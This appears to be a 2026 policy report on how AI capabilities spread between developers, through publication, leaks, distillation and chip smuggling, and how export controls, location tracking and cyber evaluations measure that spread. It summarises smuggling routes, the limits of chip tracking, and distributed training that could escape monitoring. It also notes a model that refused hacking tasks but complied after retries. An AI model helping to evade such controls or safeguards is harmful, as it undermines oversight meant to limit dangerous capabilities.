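Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3. In Cottier's view, they didn't know how useful a language model of that size would be until OpenAI announced its results. He estimated that without the GPT-3 paper and the earlier work on scaling laws, another group would have taken about six months to make either discovery, with a range of one to 18 months. In the cases he studied, publicity sped up followers the most, ahead of donated computing and free software.

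Knowing the technical details helped less than one might expect, and it helped weaker groups more than strong ones. Cottier estimated that knowing all of GPT-3's training settings would save about 8% of the computing cost. He thought the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. A developer that publishes its results but hides its training details therefore gives its strongest rivals most of what they need. Hiding the results would slow them more, but a company can't sell a product without revealing what it can do.

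He also estimated that OpenAI had delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind had delayed the Gopher paper by nine, partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. He believed both delays significantly slowed the spread but did not estimate by how much.

GPT-3 stayed scarce for much longer than GPT-2. Cottier attributes this to GPT-3 needing about a hundred times as much computing and to OpenAI releasing no smaller versions. The contrast with image generators supports his explanation. Stable Diffusion, a free rival to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, needed about a sixth of GPT-3's computing on chips up to six times as efficient. That made it roughly 36 times cheaper by his estimate, and much smaller companies could afford it.

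The study covers nine models from one field, and many of its estimates could be several times too high or too low. It includes only announced projects, so a secret government programme would not appear in it. Cottier also left out leaks and espionage because he saw no sign that they had yet played a part.

### DeepSeek-R1

The next withheld method spread faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It didn't publish the details of the training, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a reasoning model called R1 and a paper explaining its training. In DeepSeek's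 own tests, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the finished version of o1.

The core of the method was fairly simple. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model it had released in December, on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded correct answers. As training went on, the model wrote longer chains of reasoning and got more problems right. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek put the computing cost of this stage at $294,000. That figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the base model, whose final training run DeepSeek priced at about $5.6 million.

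The scarce resource was a strong base model. Once DeepSeek had one, the extra step cost little, and OpenAI had already shown that a similar step worked. After the paper appeared, a strong base model mattered less for simple demonstrations. Within a week, a group at Berkeley reported reproducing the basic effect in a small model, on one arithmetic game, for less than $30.

The 130 days measure the gap between two announcements. DeepSeek may have started on reasoning models well before September, so a group that began from nothing on the day of OpenAI's release might have taken much longer. DeepSeek also wasn't a small outsider, since it had trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips. OpenAI disputes that the work was independent, as discussed below.

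### Two laboratories and one cyber test

By 2026 two leading developers could reach the same dangerous ability within weeks of each other. In April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same exercise in 3 of 10 attempts.

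Nobody has shown that either company copied the other. A simpler explanation is that both had very large clusters and experienced staff, and the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete had been doubling every few months. Even without GPT-5.5, a later version of Mythos Preview would have advanced the frontier, since AISI found that a newer version completed the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before. If Anthropic had deleted Mythos Preview in April, the ability to finish "The Last Ones" would have been lost for a few weeks at most, and perhaps not at all, since OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5.5 by then.

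The result is evidence about the richest developers, but it gives hardly any indication of how soon a poor one could follow. Ten attempts are also too few to rank the two models with confidence. The exercise was easier than a real attack because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model started with access to it.

### Leaks

A follower can also obtain the original model. Commey models the wait for an adequate substitute as the time until the first of several routes succeeds, including independent development, theft, leaks, distillation and a rival's release. If the routes are independent and each has a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time, their rates add up. For example, if retraining the model would take two years on average, a leak four years and a rival's release one year, the rates are 0.5, 0.25 and 1 per year. They add up to 1.75, so the average wait is about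 seven months. Preventing every leak would lengthen the wait only to eight months, though leaks matter much more when the other routes are slow.

Stability AI first offered its Stable Diffusion model through a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. Because the company already planned to release them, it mainly lost the time it had set aside for precautions.

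Meta's LLaMA is the better-known case. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of these language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but this had little effect on people who already had the files. By 10 March a programmer had released software for running the smallest version on a laptop. Once the leak had removed the need for Meta's permission, the only remaining obstacle was getting the hardware to run the larger versions. In July Meta dropped most of the restrictions and released the successor, Llama 2, for nearly anyone to download.

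The LLaMA leak is weak evidence of how well a determined company can guard its weights, because Meta had given copies to many outsiders with only a licence to restrain them. But a model can leak even when few outsiders have it. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. During the GPT-2 release, when OpenAI was sharing the full model with research partners, Solaiman and colleagues had noted that each additional partner could help study the risks but also made an early leak or hack more likely. Any developer that gives a dangerous model to selected defenders first faces the same trade-off.

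### Trade secrets

Know-how can leave a company with its employees. The most serious American case so far involves Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Prosecutors accused him of copying confidential files on Google's AI chips and the software that runs its AI data centres, while he was secretly working with technology companies in China and founding one of his own. His lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had left them open to thousands of employees. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

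The verdict establishes that know-how was stolen, but not that anyone used the files to train a better model or build a better chip. The case did not concern model weights. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 suggest that documents alone may save a competent group weeks or months, not years. Chip designs could be worth more to a country that has trouble buying chips, but it would still need a factory able to make them.

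In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint because it did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file an amended one. Engineers can legally take their skills to a new employer, and such moves probably spread more know-how than theft does, although nobody has measured either.

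### Allegations of distillation

Distillation trains a model on another model's outputs without taking its weights, and it is difficult to prove from outside. Shortly after R1 appeared, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid for competing products. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. DeepSeek gave its fullest reply with the *Nature* paper, saying that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its model could have gained some ability from them indirectly.

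That reply is plausible, since machine-written text was common on the web by 2024. It would be hard to tell from the finished model whether such text was picked up by accident or copied deliberately. OpenAI has not published the account records that might settle the question.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies did not immediately respond to reporters' questions. Anthropic is well placed to report on this because it can see its own traffic, but outsiders have to trust its identification of the customers. It also competes with all three companies, and it used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips.

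Even if every figure is right, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much ability the student models gained. A developer might use 150,000 answers to train a model or to compare its own product with a competitor's. The experiments later in the report are better evidence of what distillation can transfer. But the allegations make it likely that a company selling access to millions of people will notice large-scale copying only after much of it has taken place.

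### Nuclear weapons

The best-known argument that a technology can be lost comes from a 1995 paper by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who argued that nuclear weapons could, in a sense, be "uninvented". Designers they interviewed at the American weapons laboratories said their work took years to learn and depended on judgement that was not written down. If a whole generation stopped designing and testing weapons, this tacit knowledge would die with the people who held it. Their successors would know that a bomb was possible but would have to reinvent much of the work.

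MacKenzie and Spinardi supported this by pointing out that later nuclear programmes generally took at least as long as the Manhattan Project, even though it had already shown that a bomb could work. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviets did not test a copy until 1949. Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Missing tacit knowledge was not the only cause of these delays, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which takes years however good the designers are.

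In the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tried to isolate the design problem by asking three young physicists to design a nuclear bomb from public information. They had new doctorates and no weapons experience, and usually worked two at a time. They produced a design for a plutonium bomb that the laboratory's experts apparently considered workable. But they never had to build it, and when they described a test they wanted to run, weapons scientists gave them the result. The designers in MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews could fairly reply that producing a plausible design is much easier than making a reliable weapon.

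Training a frontier model also takes tacit knowledge, some of which would probably disappear if every large training run stopped for twenty years. Smaller models would be much harder to uninvent, because Karpathy has published code that trains a model better than GPT-2 in an afternoon on eight rented chips.

The comparison with nuclear espionage fails once a trained model exists. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, which its engineers still had to build. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, so a lack of tacit knowledge hardly slows them.

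### Cryptography

Cryptography is closer to AI in this respect, because it too consists of methods and software that cost almost nothing to copy. For decades after the Second World War, government agencies such as America's National Security Agency and Britain's GCHQ did most of the serious research and kept it secret. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, found a practical way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Four years later three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who did not know of his work, found essentially the same method and published it. It became known as RSA, after their initials. GCHQ's secrecy had kept the method from others for four years, and the agency did not reveal its earlier discovery until 1997.

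RSA was public, but it required a lot of calculation for the computers of the time, which kept strong encryption from becoming widely available. By the early 1990s an ordinary personal computer could handle the calculations. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators looked into whether he had broken munitions export rules and, after three years, closed the case in 1996 without charging him. The government substantially relaxed its export rules in 2000. By then, online shopping and banking depended on encryption, and American software companies were complaining about lost sales.

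The same pressures exist in AI, where outsiders rediscover secret methods, falling computing costs bring old capabilities within reach, and companies want to sell the product abroad. But encryption mostly protects its users, so a state that lost control of it gave up a good deal of surveillance and gained safer banks and communications. Losing control of a model that helps novices make biological weapons would bring no comparable benefit. AI also depends more on scarce hardware. A mathematician could invent a new cipher with pencil and paper, whereas a frontier model still requires thousands of chips that only a handful of factories can make. Governments can restrict access to those chips, an option they did not have with encryption in the 1990s, but they lose most of that advantage once a capable model is small enough to run on a home computer.

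## Records of AI chips: production, location and smuggling

China has had a strong reason to make its own AI chips since October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of the best ones. Four years later, its leading designer, Huawei, is still far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Measured in H100-equivalents (the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 on paper), Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. None of the AI models or methods in the case histories stayed out of competitors' reach for anywhere near four years.

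### Two parts that few companies can make

An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculating, with memory that feeds it data. Factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the densest logic, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to print its finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which slows production and raises costs. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

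Memory is currently the bigger problem for Huawei. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips connected to the logic by thousands of tiny wires. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained logic from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled these parts, and Epoch AI assumes that it will use up the stockpile this year. The Chinese company CXMT has only begun to make HBM in quantity, so about half of Huawei's chips this year probably use slower, more common memory.

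SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a higher estimate of the potential supply of logic dies. It calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions a year for Huawei's Ascend chips if it used all its advanced capacity for them. This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast, since the extra dies would be of little use without enough memory.

### Who has the chips

Nvidia chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Customs records suggest that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including what China made itself.

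Large sites are difficult to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, based partly on the amount of cooling equipment visible in satellite images. The site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The total for China is less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates. One adds up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and computing rented abroad, and arrives at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other infers a total of 2.8 million from what Chinese companies seem to be using their chips for. The close match gives only limited support to either figure, because the second method involves a good deal of guesswork, as its author admits.

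### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China, so researchers estimate the number by extrapolating from known cases. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) considers two routes. In one, shell companies in third countries buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, order chips in bulk and divert some of them. Grunewald and Fist gave each input, such as the number of fronts or the share of chips they divert, a range, and ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random. The median result was 140,000 chips in 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied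 a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up the smuggled exports described in indictments and news investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each seemed to sell.

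The export-side estimate depends heavily on two cases. Of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations, 141,000 come from a case involving the server maker Supermicro and 111,000 from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The Megaspeed figure is based on the gap between the 136,000 Nvidia chips that the company reportedly imported and the about 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. It also assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, based on evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud. The figures from the Chinese side are similar, but Epoch AI borrowed part of that method from Grunewald and Fist, so the two studies are not fully independent.

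Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. A gap this large in server trade makes substantial smuggling more likely, although national trade figures often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

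### The prosecutions of 2026

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. He pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. In the indictment, prosecutors describe sales of $2.5 billion to a front company but explicitly state only that servers worth $510 million reached China. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese prosecutors described a senior manager at Nvidia as the central figure.

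A case from October shows how simple the method can be. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, of telling manufacturers that his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, where exporters could ship the hardware without a licence. Freight companies then allegedly took it on to China. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as their destination, but a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

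Courts may reject some of these charges. Enforcement also tends to come late, as with Lui, whose alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024. Grunewald and Fist report that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge of export controls, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law limits what those officers can investigate inside China, where selling the restricted chips is legal.

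Some purchases are too small to attract much attention. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months as part of larger equipment contracts.

### Export rules and location checks

In early December 2026, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that US rules allowed companies to sell to China. Exporters need a licence, which officials must refuse if they judge that the Chinese orders would reduce supply to American customers, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Nvidia says it has stopped selling H200s to China. On 17 November the Commerce Department said it would also restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional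 push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Those restrictions would make the route in the Lui case harder to use.

Congress may soon go further. On 4 December the Bloomberg reporter Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, wrote that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. The bills were not yet law:

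- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, adds that it would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.
- The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.
- The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track where their chips are and to tell the government if they suspect diversion.

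Renting remains a large gap in US export controls. A Chinese company can generally use restricted chips in a foreign data centre without breaking US rules, because the chips never enter China. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate these rentals. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House has added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act as well.

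The Chip Security Act would accept several kinds of tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, and signals from the chips themselves. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a request that only that chip can answer and timing the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because a busy network can also cause the delay.

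The industry disagrees about whether this would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that it could meet them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates shipment tracking as ready to use but tracking through secure hardware as lacking even working prototypes. Nvidia has since built anti-smuggling software, which is easier to defeat than secure hardware. In the week that congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the defence act, Nvidia said that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the software. No form of remote tracking can find a chip that its new owner has disconnected,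 although the missing signal would at least show investigators which sale to look into.

### What a small untracked share can do

Barnett argues that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share. Even if 99.9% of the world's AI chips were in monitored data centres, the remaining 0.1% would be a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 0.1% would be about 22,000.

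How much training could 22,000 H100s do in a year? The calculation needs three assumptions:

- Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training.
- Training achieves 40% of that speed, the rate that Grunewald and Fist assume, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.
- The chips run all year, or 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, in a single well-connected cluster.

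The total is then

22,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations

The same chips provide 193 million chip-hours, enough for six training runs the size of Meta's Llama 3.1. The table also includes a larger stock and a smaller one, the 27-server order in the Lui case, counted at the usual eight chips per server.

| Untracked H100s | Operations in a year | DeepSeek V3 training runs in a year | Copies of Kimi K3 they could run |
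|---|---|---|---|
| 216 (one order in the Lui case) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.7 | 6 |
| 22,000 (0.1% of the world total) | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 69 | 687 |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI's median for smuggling) | 8.3 × 10²⁷ | about 2,100 | about 20,600 |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone trying to keep a fixed capability out of reach. The servers in a single $7.6 million order would fit in one room and could repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in about 18 months. In practice it would take longer, because the team would also need to run experiments and some runs would fail. The same servers could run six copies of Kimi K3 immediately.

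The last row does not show a rival to the largest American laboratories, because smugglers sold many of the chips in lots of a few hundred or a few thousand to separate buyers, who can't easily use them for one training run. Even the 22,000 chips in the middle row are few by frontier standards. At the same efficiency, Colossus 2 could do in about a week what those chips could do in a year. A fixed stock also falls behind quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the computation used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, which comes to a factor of about 17 in two years.

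Untracked stocks may also grow, though. The world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so if 0.1% of it remains untracked, the untracked amount grows just as fast. Barnett expects that governments that foresee restrictions might stockpile chips or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Even a government that had declared every chip would then struggle to convince its rivals that it had.

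### Training over separate sites

The calculation above assumes that all the chips are in one place. Location matters because chips in ordinary training have to exchange information constantly. Each group of chips uses its own share of the examples to calculate how the weights should change. The groups then average their results before starting the next step, which may be only seconds later. Sending Kimi K3's 5.56 terabytes of 16-bit weights over a fast 10-gigabit-per-second internet connection takes about 74 minutes, so chips that exchanged that much data over such a connection at every step would be idle nearly all the time.

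Distributed training methods reduce the traffic between sites. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before averaging its changes with those of the other sites. If a step takes 20 seconds and the sites communicate every 500 steps, they have nearly three hours between exchanges, which is enough time for the transfer. Compressing the data reduces the traffic further. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective.

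Public demonstrations of training AI models over the internet have grown quickly but are still small. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that volunteers on three continents had trained on a trillion tokens. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took 6 × 10²² operations. In March 2026 the Templar project reported Covenant-72B, one of the largest models trained this way, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its training took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many. But Llama 3.1 took about 80 times as many operations as Covenant-72B in 2024, and a hundred-day run on all of Colossus 2 would take several thousand times as many as Covenant-72B.

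Large companies have already trained frontier models across several sites. Google, for example, said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data centre. But Google owned all the sites and connected them with very fast private links, so its success does not show that a hidden group could do the same over rented internet lines.

A hidden group would also be limited by memory, because with a method like DiLoCo every site has to hold a complete copy of the model and the records that training requires. For Kimi K3 that means roughly a thousand chips per site, which is a sizeable data centre. Barnett therefore suggests that governments could limit the total memory of clusters that they don't monitor. If that failed, they could lower the permitted number of chips, ask internet providers to look for the regular bursts of traffic between sites, or rely on intelligence agencies.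 Each measure is more intrusive than watching a few big data centres, and a competent group might disguise its traffic. For now, distributed training looks like a way to reproduce models well behind the frontier, and it would become more dangerous if models that far behind could do serious harm.

### Slower rivals or new suppliers

Supporters of export controls point to China's shortage of computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would be more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. The article also claims that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This is harder to believe,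 because on Epoch AI's figures a hundredfold increase would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia will make this year.

Smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to catch up with the largest American companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicts that export controls will hurt more as clusters grow. To match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, a Chinese company might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, along with the extra electricity and the engineers to make so many chips work together.

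Critics reply that export controls have pushed China to build an industry it would otherwise have neglected. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that China's share of the world memory chip market grew from almost nothing to 5% in five years, despite growing US restrictions. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and train some. If this continues, the United States will lose both chip sales to China and the ability to cut off China's supply.

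Both effects seem real, but they depend on different controls. Banning sales of finished chips gives Huawei customers, while banning sales of lithography machines limits how many it can serve. IFP argues that China would protect a market for Huawei even if American chips were available. Events in 2025 support this argument. After Washington lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip that July, Beijing restricted imports of it. Ending the American ban might therefore do less to slow Huawei than the critics hope.

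The equipment controls have slowed Chinese memory makers, but these companies are still making progress. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times, so Huawei would remain far behind in total computing power produced. Huawei could still make hundreds of thousands of chips a year, which is more than enough for any capability that needs only a few thousand.

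## Measurements of the lag and cost of catching up

Chinese developers have fewer and slower chips than American developers, but their best models have recently been only months behind. Many of these models are open-weight, so when one matches a closed model, anyone can download the equivalent. The most careful measurement of this delay, AISI's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers only hacking ability.

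### Two tests of hacking ability

AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which came out in April. It then looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well.

The first test consisted of 70 separate tasks, such as finding flaws in code, attacking websites and working out what a compiled program does. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for a technical person who knows little about security, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

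At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had appeared four months earlier. The expert-level comparison used only eight tasks. V4-Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found lags of six to ten months.

In the second test, the models attacked simulated networks. One was "The Last Ones", the 32-step exercise that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. It has about 20 computers, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model generally had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which put it just under seven months behind. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the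 next step or couldn't keep a long plan going.

V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking. V4-Pro's lag on this exercise was therefore more than seven months, above AISI's main finding of four to seven months. However, AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than separate tasks.

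The open-weight models were also cheaper at the developers' advertised prices:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Average task that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average task that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

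AISI did not buy the open-weight models' answers from their developers, so its real costs may have been different. V4-Pro also made less progress through the network for $1.19 than GLM-5.2 did for $46.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance. Their safeguards barely interfered with the tests. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, mostly reverse engineering, but complied after a few retries. AISI warns against applying the results to abilities other than hacking.

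### Why estimates differ

Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, gives an estimate for general ability that is close to AISI's for hacking. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, calculated a lag of 4.4 months using data from the research group METR, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. METR measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on the hours a human expert would need. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a range of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

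The averages hide large disagreements about individual models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested both models in AISI's study. CAISI (2026) put V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but found its overall ability closer to GPT-5.2's, a model from December 2025.

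| Basis of the estimate | Lag of V4-Pro | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests | 2 months | – |
| AISI's separate hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI's "The Last Ones" | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
| CAISI's tests across several fields | 8 months | 6 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose which results to report, while CAISI committed to a list of tests in advance and included some that are not public, so developers could not have trained on them. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. V4-Pro scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

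Easy tests also make models look more alike than they are. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, but on PortBench they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. If a developer reported only the mathematics scores, its model would appear to have almost caught up.

Evaluators also have to convert scores into months. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. If θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty, the probability of success is

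p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI measures the lag as the time since American models first reached V4-Pro's level, which they did with GPT-5 about eight months earlier. An eight-month lag can therefore mean a small or a large difference in ability, depending on how fast the leading models improved in that time.

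The amount of computing that testers allow can also affect the results. In a summary of another of its studies, AISI reports that raising the limit changes how capable models appear and how fast the frontier seems to move. The limit probably did not distort the July comparison, because each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks.

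Trends in the lag are even less certain than the lag itself. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models starting 4.4 months behind would catch up in about eleven months and lead from the summer of 2027, which seems unlikely. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

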